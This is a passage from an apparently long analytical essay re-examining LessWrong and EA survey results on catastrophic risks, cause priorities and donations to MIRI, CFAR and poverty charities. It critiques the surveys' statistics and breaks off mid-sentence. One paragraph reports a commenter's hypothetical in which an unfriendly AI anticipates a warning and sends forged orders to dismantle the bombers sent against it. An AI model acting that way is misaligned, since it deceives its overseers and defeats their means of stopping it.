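People who thought MIRI's mission more important were slightly less confident that humanity would reach 2100 intact (a correlation of −0.174), as were people who gave more to MIRI and CFAR (−0.132). Both correlations are weak. Estimates of humanity's chances account for only about 3% of the variation in how people rated the mission.

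The same mistake may explain an earlier result. In 2011 Alexander reported that people who thought a catastrophe likely were also more likely to believe in aliens, a result that he said had also puzzled him in 2009. A reader offered an explanation based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops most civilisations before they spread across the stars. If aliens are common but we never see them, whatever stops them may still be ahead of us. However, the correlation may never have existed. In 2014 the correlation between belief in aliens and the mislabelled column was positive (0.122), so people who believed in aliens were more confident of survival. Either the relationship reversed after 2011, or Alexander had misread the earlier columns as well. Reanalysing the public 2011 data would show which.

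### Who named unfriendly AI

A reader reanalysed the 2011 data in the comments on the results, to see whether people with closer ties to LessWrong answered differently. The reader used the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question in percentages, and combined their karma, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their time in the community into a single score. People with higher scores more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They also expected an earlier singularity and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without disaster.

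The reader used a fairly strict standard, reporting a clear difference only where chance would produce one less than 1% of the time. They checked about two dozen questions, so chance alone would be expected to produce about 0.25 false results, and they found many more differences than that. The finding about AI also held when they used only karma and reading, without time in the community. But they didn't report the size of the difference, and for questions with several categories they judged by eye which category was responsible. It's therefore impossible to tell from the comment whether 20% or 40% of the most committed readers named AI.

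The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading the Sequences probably persuaded some people that AI was dangerous, and people who already thought so were probably more willing to read hundreds of essays by someone who agreed with them.

Respondents with a background in computing answered much like respondents overall. After someone suggested that computer scientists would be especially inclined to see AI as the biggest threat, another reader checked the 2012 data. Among respondents who worked in or studied computing, 14.4% named unfriendly AI and 23.7% named a bioengineered pandemic, compared with 13.5% and 23% of all respondents.

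Alexander's 2014 results don't include such a breakdown for effective altruists, but his public data for 2013 and 2014 include both answers, so anyone with the files could make one. The published totals limit how many effective altruists can have voted for AI. In 2014, 422 respondents identified as effective altruists and 244 of all respondents named AI, so at least 178 effective altruists (42%) named something else or nothing. The same calculation gives at least 50% in 2013 and 59% in 2016. The real figures must be a good deal higher, unless nobody outside effective altruism voted for AI. There was therefore no consensus among LessWrong's effective altruists that AI was the likeliest catastrophe, but the totals don't show whether they were more likely than other readers to think so.

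### Had MIRI failed to persuade its own readers?

One reader thought the 2011 results looked bad for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). About 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% chose unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. The reader wondered whether the subject was too hard for most people, whether the Institute had explained it badly, or whether the respondents were right.

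One reader replied that if 83.5% had named AI, rather than 16.5%, people would have taken it as proof of groupthink. Another had expected LessWrong to exaggerate the danger of AI, since concern about AI was part of the reason the site existed, and became somewhat less confident of this after seeing the votes. A small update seems reasonable, because nobody knows what share of the votes AI deserved, and 16.5% could still be far too high.

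The reader who complained about persuasion assumed that the Sequences were meant to convince people that AI was the most likely way for most of humanity to die before 2100. As another commenter noted, they only needed to claim that it was a serious risk. The 2014 ratings suggest that MIRI had done quite well at persuading people of that, since at least half of those who rated its mission agreed that it was very important. The ratings came three years later and from a partly different group, so they don't strictly refute what the reader said about 2011. But they show how far the catastrophe question can understate support for work on AI.

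Readers could also vote for another catastrophe and still support MIRI because friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that shares human goals, might be the best defence against all the other disasters. One commenter described a hypothetical world in which other problems would kill everyone in 2100 unless friendly AI arrived first to prevent them, and in which unfriendly AI would kill everyone if it came before friendly AI. People in that world might well expect something other than AI to kill them, yet building friendly AI would be their only hope. Another reader objected that this depends on timing. If friendly AI is fifty years away and an engineered plague might come in ten or twenty, somebody has to work on the plague directly.

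In a discussion of the 2013 results, one reader asked people who had voted for AI why they didn't consider nanotechnology or biotechnology a much greater danger. The reader argued that simpler AI tools would presumably come before a fully general AI, and that hostile people could use them to build terrible weapons in the meantime. The person who replied dealt mainly with grey goo, meaning runaway self-replicating machines. They argued that accidental goo would probably stop by itself, because its designers would have given it a limited source of energy and no ability to refine its own materials. If it did spread, a radio warning would travel faster than the goo, whereas an unfriendly AI would have anticipated the warning and already sent forged orders to take the bombers apart for maintenance. This is a decent argument that AI would be harder to stop than grey goo, but it does little to show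 that AI is a more likely catastrophe than an engineered virus, which people could release deliberately and which would get its energy from its victims.

### Had LessWrong neglected pandemics?

Other readers took the votes at face value and concluded that the community was worrying about the wrong thing. In 2012 one noted that almost a third of respondents had named a pandemic of some kind, and suspected that LessWrong's discussions of risk were "somewhat misallocated". Two years later, a commenter said that pandemics had led for three years running, though it was actually four, and that as far as they knew the community had done almost nothing to prevent them. They resolved to do more about it in the coming year than post another comment. Someone else joked that people should build more AIs so that pandemics would lose their lead.

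The serious reply was that the most likely disaster isn't necessarily the one where extra help does the most good. A commenter who had looked at GiveWell's research said the United States spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anybody spent on risks from AI. The commenter argued that an ordinary LessWrong reader could add very little to that, and should leave pandemics to the World Health Organization and work on something others had overlooked.

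The reasoning is easiest to see as a formula:

good done by a donation = probability of the disaster × how bad it would be × fraction of the risk the donation removes

Answers to the catastrophe question only rank catastrophes by likelihood, the first term, and don't give probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic has a 6% chance of happening and unfriendly AI a 3% chance, and that they would be equally bad. If a million dollars removes one ten-thousandth of the pandemic risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0006 percentage points. If the same sum removes one thousandth of the AI risk, because the field is so small, it lowers the chance by 0.003 points, five times as much. A donor with these beliefs should give to AI research even though they would choose pandemics as the most likely catastrophe on the survey.

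The answer then depends on that last term, which spending measures only roughly. A field may get little money because nobody has noticed it or because nobody knows what to do with the money. Most biosecurity spending also goes to threats far milder than a disease that kills 90% of humanity, so the worst cases could still be neglected despite the $6 billion. One commenter replied that people who couldn't do useful research on pandemics could still donate money. Another thought that effective altruists were already helping, because diseases such as AIDS and Ebola might never have spread so far if poor countries had had better medical care. The defender of AI work agreed that reducing poverty lowered the risk of pandemics, but thought this approach was slow and indirect.

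## Which causes effective altruists said they supported

The EA Surveys' question about which causes should get resources is closer to a practical decision than the LessWrong question about the most likely catastrophe. In both EA Surveys, more effective altruists backed work on global poverty than any other cause. In 2014, 41% supported work on AI risk, and in 2015 at most 9.4% called it the top priority. These percentages come from different questions, so they don't show that support for AI work fell.

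### The ten options in 2014

The 2014 questionnaire listed ten causes and let people tick as many as they liked. Someone later quoted the question in a forum discussion as "Which of the following causes do you think you should devote resources to?" Hurford and colleagues counted the ticks among their 813 EAs:

| Cause | EAs who ticked it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71.2% |
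| Metacharity | 422 | 51.9% |
| Rationality | 411 | 50.6% |
| Cause prioritization | 345 | 42.4% |
| AI risk | 332 | 40.8% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39.0% |
| Other existential risk | 301 | 37.0% |
| Animals | 296 | 36.4% |
| Politics | 291 | 35.8% |
| Far future | 233 | 28.7% |

Respondents ticked 3,527 boxes in total, an average of 4.3 each. The results measure approval, as in an election where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Someone who would give 95% of the movement's money to AI research and someone who would give 5% could both tick the AI box, and their answers would count the same.

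People could tick more than one cause, so the totals don't show which cause they preferred. For example, 579 people ticked poverty and 422 ticked metacharity. According to a forum comment on the results, 683 different people ticked at least one of the two, which means that 318 ticked both, 261 ticked poverty but not metacharity, and 104 ticked metacharity but not poverty. In a straight choice between the two, metacharity would win by 422 to 261 if all 318 preferred it, and poverty would win by 579 to 104 if they all preferred poverty.

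The question was about what "you" should devote resources to, so people could also care about a problem without ticking its box. Of the 127 vegans in the sample, 76% ticked animals, as did 49% of the 142 vegetarians and 8% of the 251 people who ate meat without trying to cut down. About a quarter of the vegans and half of the vegetarians left the box empty, which is probably too many to be explained by people avoiding meat for their health or the climate. Many of them probably thought their money or time would do more good elsewhere.

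Some of the short names in the results are misleading. The questionnaire listed AI risk as "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)", and its far-future option was for concerns "besides existential risk". "Rationality" was short for "Improving rationality or science". One reader, who strongly favoured better science but didn't care much about the kind of rationality training CFAR offered, pointed out that these were very different things. Hurford agreed that dropping "science" from the name was a mistake and promised to separate the two in future. The 411 ticks for the combined option therefore don't measure how many effective altruists supported the rationalist community's own work.

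The survey had no option for pandemics. People who worried about engineered diseases presumably ticked "Existential risk (other)", which also covered nuclear war and asteroids. AI got 332 ticks, slightly more than the 301 for all other existential risks together. This is compatible with LessWrong readers' choice that year of an engineered pandemic as the most likely catastrophe, since they were voting only on likelihood.

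The order of the causes in the middle of the table may be wrong. *Effective altruism survey results* (2015), an independent web page for plotting the raw data, says that some columns are mixed up in the first 17 entries of the main file. If the cause columns were among them, and Hurford and colleagues used those entries without correcting them, any count could be wrong by up to 17. Only 26 ticks separate environmentalism, other existential risk, animals and politics, so errors of that size could change their order, though they couldn't eliminate poverty's lead of 157.

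### Ten causes or four

"Four focus areas of effective altruism", a 2013 LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, divides the movement into its usual four areas. Hurford and colleagues write that a reader of the post would expect a roughly even split between the four, but that poverty "emerges as a clear leader". They count AI and other existential risks under the far future.

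This compares poverty, which had one box on the questionnaire, with areas that had several. Hurford and colleagues saw the problem and also counted the people who had ticked at least one box in a wider group:

| Area | Most ticks for a single option | People who ticked at least one option |
|---|---|---|
| Metacharity, rationality, cause prioritization | 422 | 616 (75.8%) |
| Poverty | 579 | 579 (71.2%) |
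| AI, other existential risk, far future | 332 | 441 (54.2%) |
| Animals | 296 | 296 (36.4%) |

With this grouping, metacharity comes first and poverty second. The far future stays third but rises from 41% of the sample to 54%. Adding up ticks instead of counting people would have been a mistake, because the three far-future options received 866 ticks from a sample of only 813 people.

One reader objected that Hurford and colleagues shouldn't have presented poverty's lead as a finding. The reader compared their report to a survey of religion that lists Anglicans and Catholics separately, cites a scholar who divides the world's religions into Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism, and then announces that Hinduism is the most popular of the four. The scholar's scheme requires adding the Anglicans and Catholics together, the reader argued, so doing so isn't just an alternative interpretation.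 Hurford replied that the grouping was a matter of opinion and that the report gave both versions for that reason.

The reader is right about the far-future options, since Hurford and colleagues also put AI, existential risk and the far future in one area when they described Muehlhauser's scheme. The case for grouping metacharity with rationality is less clear. Another commenter doubted that the two were as close as two branches of Christianity, but accepted that Muehlhauser's post had put them together. The reader argued that organisations of both kinds try to increase the number of altruists, make them more capable or point them at better projects. That is a fair description of CFAR and 80,000 Hours, but not of somebody who ticked "Improving rationality or science" because they wanted researchers to share their data. An unknown number of the 616 are in the group only because of that label.

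The options also overlap, and grouping them differently would not fix this. Poverty, animals and AI are problems to solve, while politics and rationality are methods. A person could support political campaigns as a way of helping the poor, farm animals or the climate, so someone who ticks both poverty and politics may have one goal or two. Cause prioritization means research into which problems deserve attention, which is hard to object to whatever answer you expect. A commenter on the 2017 survey, which had a similar list, suggested asking separately about people's goals and their preferred means.

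Another commenter on McCormick's *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017), which reports that survey's results on causes, pointed out that "poverty" already combined health, education and economic programmes, so combining AI with the rest of the far future was at least as reasonable. If the 2014 questionnaire had offered separate boxes for malaria nets, schooling and cash transfers, each might have fallen below metacharity. But more than 579 people could easily have ticked at least one, because someone sceptical of foreign aid might still have liked one of the three.

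In the survey, 332 of the 813 people sampled (41%) supported work on AI. A larger group of 441 people (54%) thought effective altruists should put resources into the long-term future, but at least 109 of them didn't tick AI, so the 54% figure overstates support for AI work. At least 98 of the 332 AI supporters must also have ticked poverty, because the two groups add up to 911 people, more than the whole sample. The real overlap was probably much larger, given how many boxes people ticked.

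### The test of poverty's lead

Hurford and colleagues reported in a footnote that poverty's lead was statistically significant on a t-test, with p below 0.0001. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, is true. Here, the null hypothesis was that effective altruists supported the four areas in exactly equal proportions.

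A commenter called the assumption that the four causes were equally popular "obviously nonsense". There was no reason to expect equal support for unrelated causes, so rejecting the idea didn't require a survey, and with 813 people even a fairly small difference would give a tiny p-value. The commenter thought the ratios were more informative. Poverty had less than twice as many supporters as animals (579 to 296), and the commenter wouldn't have been shocked by a tenfold difference between two of the areas. On this reading, the main finding was that the sample was roughly evenly split, the opposite of what Hurford and colleagues had concluded. Hurford agreed that the test was unnecessary and misleading, but said others had asked him for more tests of this kind.

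The commenter was right about the test, but "roughly evenly split" goes too far. When people can tick every cause they like, the totals tend to be closer together, because someone who ticks both poverty and animals adds one to both counts even if they strongly prefer one. In the 2015 survey, where respondents could single out a top priority, about four times as many people chose poverty as chose the next cause. The most popular area in 2014 having twice the support of the least popular is therefore compatible with a very uneven split in first choices.

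### Ten people and three questions

The rating scale that the organisers adopted in 2015 has five levels. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives the wording used in that year's survey, which in short is:

1. The cause should get no resources.
2. It isn't a priority but should get some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
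5. It should be the top priority.

Suppose ten effective altruists rate three causes on this scale, and on a 2014-style question they would tick every cause they rate 4 or 5. Four think AI is the top priority, three think poverty is, and three think animals are.

| Cause | Ratings from the four AI supporters | Ratings from the three poverty supporters | Ratings from the three animal supporters | Ticks | Average rating | First choices |
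|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 4 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Animals | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| AI risk | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |

If the organisers let people tick several causes, all ten tick poverty and the fewest tick AI. If everyone must choose one cause, AI gets the most votes. If the organisers ask for ratings, the leading cause depends on which figure they publish, because poverty has the highest average and AI has the most "top priority" ratings. Only the ratings show that six of the ten people would give AI nothing.

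Now suppose that the four AI supporters change their minds slightly, rating poverty 5 and AI 4. Nobody's ticks change, so a survey like the one in 2014 would have the same results. But in a forced choice, AI would fall from four votes to none, and poverty would rise from three to seven.

The number of ticks also depends on how much support people think is enough for a tick. If these ten people ticked every cause they thought deserved at least some resources (a rating of 2 or more), animals would get ten ticks instead of six and tie with poverty, even though nobody's opinions had changed. In 2014, each of the 813 respondents had to choose their own threshold.

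No question format is best for every purpose. Approval, or the number of people who would give AI nothing, is more useful for judging whether the movement would welcome an AI charity. First choices are probably better for predicting where people will donate next. Neither is much use for deciding how a community should divide a budget, since a person's second choice might deserve nearly as much as their first or almost nothing. In a much later survey, reported in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, respondents were asked directly to divide 100% of the movement's resources among broad areas. The 2014 and 2015 surveys had no such question.

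### The 2015 survey

Rethink Priorities notes that the 2014 survey had only yes-or-no answers on causes and that every survey since 2015 has used ratings. McCormick says the 2017 survey used the same scale as previous years, which ran from "The top priority" to a statement that no EA resources should go to the cause. There was no survey in 2016, so McCormick must mean the 2015 scale.

Among the 2,352 effective altruists in the 2015 sample, .impact found that 37% rated poverty the top priority. Cause prioritization was next at 9.4%, so at most 9.4% can have put AI risk first.

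The 37% may not be a share of first choices, because people can give several causes the top rating on a rating scale unless the organisers prevent it. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* shows the instruction "Please choose one" beside the top rating, while in the *EA Survey 2019 Series* people could give it to more than one cause. If respondents in 2015 could do the same, some of the 37% may have rated AI or animals as highly as poverty.

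Poverty would still come first in 2015 if related causes were grouped, unlike in 2014, when more people ticked something in the metacharity group than ticked poverty. The 2015 list had one option for AI and another for other far-future causes. Each received the top rating from at most 9.4% of the sample, so at most 18.8% gave it to either. At most 28.2% gave it to cause prioritization, metacharity or rationality. Poverty's share was higher than both of these maximums. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two years is that many effective altruists approved of building up the movement and improving its research but didn't think this mattered most.

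Most results from the two years can't be compared because the question changed. Poverty fell from 71% to 37% and AI from 41% to 9.4% or less, but the earlier figures count everyone who thought they should put resources into the cause, while the later ones count only those who gave it the highest rating. Both percentages would have dropped even if respondents' views had stayed the same. The change in question could also explain why cause prioritization rose from fourth place to second.

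Adding up several levels of the 2015 scale doesn't make it comparable with the 2014 tick boxes, because the choice of which levels count as a tick is arbitrary. McCormick reports that about 16% of effective altruists had earlier thought AI should get no resources. She attributes this to both 2014 and 2015, but it must come from 2015, because respondents couldn't express that view in 2014. An empty box that year might have meant anything from "this is worthless" to "this is my sixth favourite". If the 16% is a share of the people who rated AI, the other 84% thought AI should get at least some resources, compared with the 41% who ticked it in 2014. By that count, support for AI work roughly doubled in a year and a half, but if only top ratings are counted, it fell sharply.

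The 2014 question also differed in wording from the scale McCormick describes, because it was about what "you" should devote resources to and the scale was about the whole movement's resources. A student with $200 to give could reasonably tick only poverty and still want a movement of several thousand people to fund some AI research.

Poverty was the most popular single cause in both 2014 and 2015, and this comparison holds even though the two surveys measured support quite differently. McCormick overstates the result by writing that respondents "overwhelmingly identified" poverty as the top priority in 2014, since that year's survey didn't ask for a top priority. Later analysts mostly started with 2015. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, compared the ratings of people who took both the 2015 and the 2017 surveys, and Pedersen and Moss begin their trend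 in 2015, which they call the year of the first EA Survey.

### Existential risk by referrer

LessWrong was the most common route into the 2014 survey, so its readers' views had a large effect on the totals. The survey software recorded which link each respondent had clicked, and Hurford and colleagues compared the three groups large enough to analyse:

| Referrer | EAs | Supported poverty | Supported existential risk |
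|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 65.6% | 45.5% |
| EA Facebook group | 165 | 75.8% | 40.0% |
| Personal contact | 121 | 71.1% | 33.9% |

Even among people who came from LessWrong, poverty had more support than existential risk. It is unclear whether LessWrong's 45.5% is meaningfully higher than the other two figures, because Hurford and colleagues contradict themselves. They mark the difference in existential-risk support with three asterisks (p < 0.001) in their table, and write in the main text that people from LessWrong were more likely to support it, "no surprise there". But just below the table, they write that there were no statistically significant differences in cause choice, and that "surprisingly" LessWrong was not significantly more likely to endorse existential risk.

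A chi-square test on the three groups supports the last of these statements. The percentages correspond to 131, 66 and 41 supporters, or 238 out of 574 people (41.5%). If all three groups had really had that level of support, the expected numbers would be about 119.4, 68.4 and 50.2. The test statistic adds up the differences between observed (O) and expected (E) numbers, for supporters and non-supporters in each group:

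χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E ≈ 4.9

With three groups there are two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.085. If the groups were the same, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. This is weak evidence of a difference, far short of the significance level that three asterisks usually mark.

However, according to a footnote to the table, Hurford and colleagues tested all the referrer groups, including those they didn't list. The unlisted groups contain another 239 people, nearly all of whom had arrived by a route the software couldn't track. Their answers could have produced the asterisks, and it's possible to estimate them.

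The table does not define its "% X-risk" column. If the column means the AI option, which 332 people ticked, then 94 of the remaining 239 people (39%) supported it. Treating those 239 as a fourth group gives a chi-square of about 5.3 and a p-value of about 0.15, which would not justify any asterisks. If the column means "Existential risk (other)", which 301 people ticked, only 63 of the 239 (26%) supported it. The chi-square is then about 21.6, with p below 0.001, as marked in the table. The column could also count everybody who ticked either option, but then the result would merit three asterisks only if at least 55% of the remaining people ticked one of them, and LessWrong would no longer stand out as the main text implies.

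So the column is most likely "Existential risk (other)". In that case, 45% of the people from LessWrong supported it, compared with 170 of the other 525 (32%), and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The table and the main text would both be right, and the sentences below the table would be wrong. The percentages would also exclude AI, so they wouldn't measure how much LessWrong contributed to support for AI work. The raw data are public, so counting the ticks by referrer could settle which column it is.

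The mistake also affects the report's argument about its sample. Hurford and colleagues argued that reaching too many people through LessWrong would matter less because those respondents supposedly did not differ from others in the causes they chose. If LessWrong respondents did favour existential-risk work more than others, a sample with too many of them would exaggerate its popularity.

In 2015 the team again compared people who had reached the survey by different routes and found no statistically significant difference in their primary cause, although the groups differed in gender and in how much meat they ate. This is consistent with the 2014 result, because two groups can agree that poverty comes first and still differ in how many of their members would also support work on existential risk.

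## Where respondents gave their money

Respondents' donations are a useful check on their stated views, because they could tick a cause or name a catastrophe without spending any money. In the surveys that had a list of charities, more people gave to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for mosquito nets in poor countries, than to any other charity on the list. MIRI had fewer donors, and a few very large gifts made up much of the money that LessWrong readers reported giving to MIRI and CFAR.

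Charities rank differently depending on whether donations are measured by the number of donors, the total given, or the amount a typical respondent gave. In 2016, more than twice as many LessWrong respondents gave to Wikipedia as to MIRI, but Wikipedia received less than a tenth as much money. All amounts are self-reported.

### Gifts to MIRI and CFAR, 2012–2014

For each of these years, Alexander published the mean and median donation and the number of people who answered. Multiplying the mean by the number of answers gives the total donated.

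| Survey | Recipient | Answers | Mean | Median | Total (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All charity | 950 | $444 | $30 | $422,000 |
| 2012 | Singularity Institute and CFAR | 961 | $309 | $0 | $297,000 |
| 2012 | Research on ageing | 953 | $13 | $0 | $12,000 |
| 2013 | All charity | 1,231 | $1,181 | $50 | $1,454,000 |
| 2013 | MIRI and CFAR | 1,191 | $307 | $0 | $366,000 |
| 2013 | Other existential-risk charities | 1,150 | $6 | $0 | $7,000 |
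| 2014 | All charity | 1,009 | $1,997 | $100 | $2,015,000 |
| 2014 | MIRI and CFAR | 1,011 | $512 | $0 | $517,000 |
| 2014 | Other existential-risk charities | 980 | $62.50 | $0 | $61,000 |

The typical respondent gave nothing to MIRI or CFAR in any of these years. The 75th percentile was zero, so at most about a quarter of those who answered gave anything.

The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, shows how much depended on a few donors. In *2014 Survey Results* it is $5,517 for MIRI and CFAR, more than ten times the mean. This puts a lower limit on the largest gift:

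largest gift ≥ (SD² + mean²) / mean = (5,517² + 512²) / 512 ≈ $60,000

The right-hand side is the average size of the gift that a randomly chosen donated dollar came from. For the $517,000 donated, that average is about $60,000, so at least one gift must have been that large. The money was as concentrated as if eight or nine people had given $60,000 each and the other thousand had given nothing. The same calculation gives a largest gift of at least $50,000 in 2012 and $58,000 in 2013.

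It's unclear whether respondents included these gifts when they reported their total donations to charity. If they did, MIRI and CFAR received about a quarter of all the money in 2013 and 2014. But in 2012 at least one large donor seems to have left them out. No answer in a sample of *n* people can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so nobody can have reported giving more than about $36,000 to all charity that year. Yet somebody reported giving at least $50,000 to the Singularity Institute and CFAR. That person either excluded the gift from their charity total or skipped the question about charity, unless Alexander deleted their answer as an outlier. Respondents gave a total of between $422,000 and $719,000 in 2012, depending on how the others counted such gifts.

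### Comparison with MIRI's accounts

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises MIRI's tax filings, which show contributions of $1.01 million in 2012, $1.33 million in 2013 and $1.24 million in 2014. The survey totals for MIRI and CFAR equal 30%, 28% and 42% of these amounts. Contributions are a better comparison than total revenue, which in 2012 also included nearly $300,000 from programmes and more than $330,000 from selling assets.

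These percentages overstate respondents' share of MIRI's funding, because some of the money went to CFAR. This matters less for 2012, when CFAR was still developing inside MIRI and many donations are hard to assign to one or the other, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Their finances were fully separate by 2013. The 2016 survey had separate questions for the two, and CFAR received 47% of the combined amount. If the split was similar in 2014, respondents gave MIRI about $270,000, or 22% of its contributions.

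The survey also missed MIRI's biggest donors. Between March 2013 and the end of February 2014, MIRI received $525,000 in cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel and $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. McCaleb's gift alone exceeds the total respondents reported giving to MIRI and CFAR in 2013. The standard deviation for that year rules out any gift above about $145,000, so Thiel's isn't in the data either. Other individuals gave MIRI $690,000, including employer matching. The survey total is about half of that, though it covers a slightly different period and includes gifts to CFAR.

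LessWrong probably mattered more to MIRI's funding than the number of donors in the survey suggests. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of the about 35 who replied, 21 had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

By 2016 the survey captured much less of the money donated to MIRI. Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that 263 donors had given $631,957 in that fundraiser alone. The 2016 survey asked about the past year and found 100 MIRI donors, who had given about $142,000 in total. They were at most 38% of MIRI's donors, and their gifts equaled only 9% of its 2015 contributions. Respondents' combined gifts to MIRI and CFAR were about $248,000 lower than in 2014, but the whole drop could be due to four or five large donors skipping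 the survey.

### Donations by charity in 2016

The 2016 LessWrong survey was the first to ask how much people had given to particular charities. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports the total and mean donation for each charity, and dividing the total by the mean gives the number of donors. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and the Deworm the World Initiative support treatment for parasitic worms, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households.

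| Recipient | Donors | Total | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | 254 | $483,935 | $300 |
| Wikipedia | 240 | $12,766 | $20 |
| GiveDirectly | 108 | $154,410 | $450 |
| Political campaigns | 105 | $38,444 | $50 |
| MIRI | 100 | $141,793 | $100 |
| Animal rights charities | 76 | $83,130 | $154 |
| SCI | 57 | $47,908 | $200 |
| Charities combating global warming | 53 | $13,012 | $100 |
| Deworm the World | 51 | $28,820 | $150 |
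| CFAR | 40 | $127,101 | $150 |
| Charities combating nuclear risk | 6 | $491 | $75 |

MIRI ranks fifth in this table by number of donors, third by total donations, and joint seventh by median gift. CFAR had the second-fewest donors but received nearly as much as MIRI because its average gift was $3,178. AMF had the most donors and the highest total, but the median gift to GiveDirectly was larger. Respondents also gave $565,000 to unlisted charities, more than they gave to AMF, and $169,000 to existential-risk charities other than MIRI and CFAR. Some of that money may have funded work on AI, so respondents may have given more than $142,000 to the cause.

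The four poverty charities in the table received about $715,000, five times as much as MIRI. Four people gave a total of $1,083 to bug-rights charities, an option the organisers had included as a joke.

The 2016 averages aren't comparable with Alexander's because they seem to leave out people who gave nothing. The mean amount given to all charity was $2,915 and the median $353, but these figures cover only 820 people, about half as many as answered the nearby questions on effective altruism. The most common amount was $100, whereas in each of Alexander's three surveys at least a quarter of the people who answered had given zero.

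### Donations in the EA Surveys

For the 2014 EA Survey, 588 effective altruists reported what they had given in 2013. Hurford and colleagues found that the donations totaled $5.23 million, with a mean of $8,906 and a median of $450. One donor gave $2 million, 38% of the total, and without that gift the mean would have been about $5,500. Another 127 people gave nothing. The top 10% of donors gave at least $8,700, and the top 1% gave at least $108,000.

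Hurford and colleagues also calculated donations as a share of income for the 362 people with usable figures and incomes above $10,000. The median was 3.2%. Eighty-four people (23%) gave at least a tenth of their income, and 16 gave at least half.

Their ranking of charities uses the number of donors:

- AMF had 211, SCI 114 and GiveDirectly 101. These were GiveWell's three recommended charities for 2013.
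- MIRI had 77.
- GiveWell had 46 for its own work, and CFAR had 45.
- Deworm the World had 43.
- The largest animal charities were Vegan Outreach, with 27, and The Humane League, with 22.

The summary of the report calls MIRI the fourth largest donation target, a ranking based on the number of donors. The report gives no amounts for individual charities. The $2 million donor could have greatly changed a ranking by money, but added only one to the count for each charity they supported.

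The report's figures for people who gave to several charities must be wrong. Hurford and colleagues write that 213 people gave to at least one charity and 95 of them to at least two, with six giving to five or more and two of those giving to seven. Those 213 people could have made at most 512 choices of charity, but the list of charities adds up to 764.

In the 2015 EA Survey, .impact found that effective altruists had given $6.77 million in 2014, with a median of $330. AMF, SCI and GiveDirectly were again the most popular charities. The survey didn't ask how much people gave to each charity, so this ranking is also based on the number of donors. 885 people had given to an organisation within the movement or recommended by it.

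Several readers thought the $330 median was embarrassingly low, but one of them noted that 37% of respondents had first got involved in effective altruism in 2015, after the year the question covered, and another 24% during 2014. Among the 467 people who had been involved since 2013 or earlier, the median was $1,500. That figure may overestimate what newcomers would eventually give, because people who lose interest in effective altruism are less likely to take the survey and those who remain are probably more committed. Only 56 people had donations on record from both surveys, and their median increase was $296.

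The median donation was also low among people who were "earning to give", who had chosen a career in order to donate much of their pay. *EA donations* (2016), a blog post that quotes the full 2015 report, says that 316 such people donated $2.72 million, or 40% of all the money in the survey. But the median for the 236 who weren't students was $783, lower than for non-students in general. Many of them were apparently waiting to donate, since the median was $1,933 for the 112 who thought it was better to act now and $131 for the 59 who preferred to invest and act later.

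The blogger still found $1,933 "severely embarrassing", since these people had planned their careers around giving and didn't believe in waiting to give. Rohin Shah, a commenter, pointed out that it would be about 2% of a $100,000 salary, similar to the share an ordinary American household gives. The criticism seems fair for people who already held these views in 2014. However, respondents took the survey in late 2015 or after, and reported their 2014 donations alongside their current beliefs and career plans. Some of the 112 may not have heard of earning to give when they made those donations.

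### The claim that the median was zero

In the 2013 LessWrong survey, Alexander found that 412 effective altruists had given an average of $2,503 to charity, and 853 other respondents an average of $523. The effective altruists were a third of these respondents and gave 70% of the money. They gave an average of $800 to MIRI and CFAR, compared with $53 for the others. The others' gifts to MIRI and CFAR totaled only about $45,000, so the donor who gave at least $58,000 was almost certainly an effective altruist. That gift accounts for at least $140 of the $800 average.

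Alexander also reported that effective altruists gave 3.5% of their income and others 1%. This comparison is less reliable because something went wrong in the calculation. He wrote that 602 of the 947 people in it had given nothing, but only 450 people in the larger group that reported donations had given nothing.

The online critic su3su2u1 claimed that the median donation for an effective altruist in the LessWrong survey was zero. Alexander replied that many effective altruists were young and would give more once they had money. As a trainee doctor, he was giving 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, and he hoped to eventually give $25,000 to $50,000.

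Branwen checked both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, using the public data from 2013 and 2014 after removing repeat respondents. The median donation was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for everyone else. Branwen also ran a test that compares donations only by rank, so very large gifts carry no extra weight. If the two groups gave alike, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 20 million.

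The critic's figure was therefore wrong, although $100 is not much more than zero. In *LW survey*, a discussion of the analysis, Branwen guessed that the critic's software had treated blank answers as zeros. That probably isn't enough to explain the error, because only 56 of the 468 effective altruists in 2013 left out their donations. Unless effective altruists were more likely than other respondents to give nothing, counting the blanks would bring the zeros to about 43%, and a median of zero requires at least half. The critic may have misread Alexander's published results, where the median for gifts to MIRI and CFAR is zero and appears directly below the median for all charity.

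Branwen then used regression to compare effective altruists with other people of the same age and income. In the simplest version, the best fit was:

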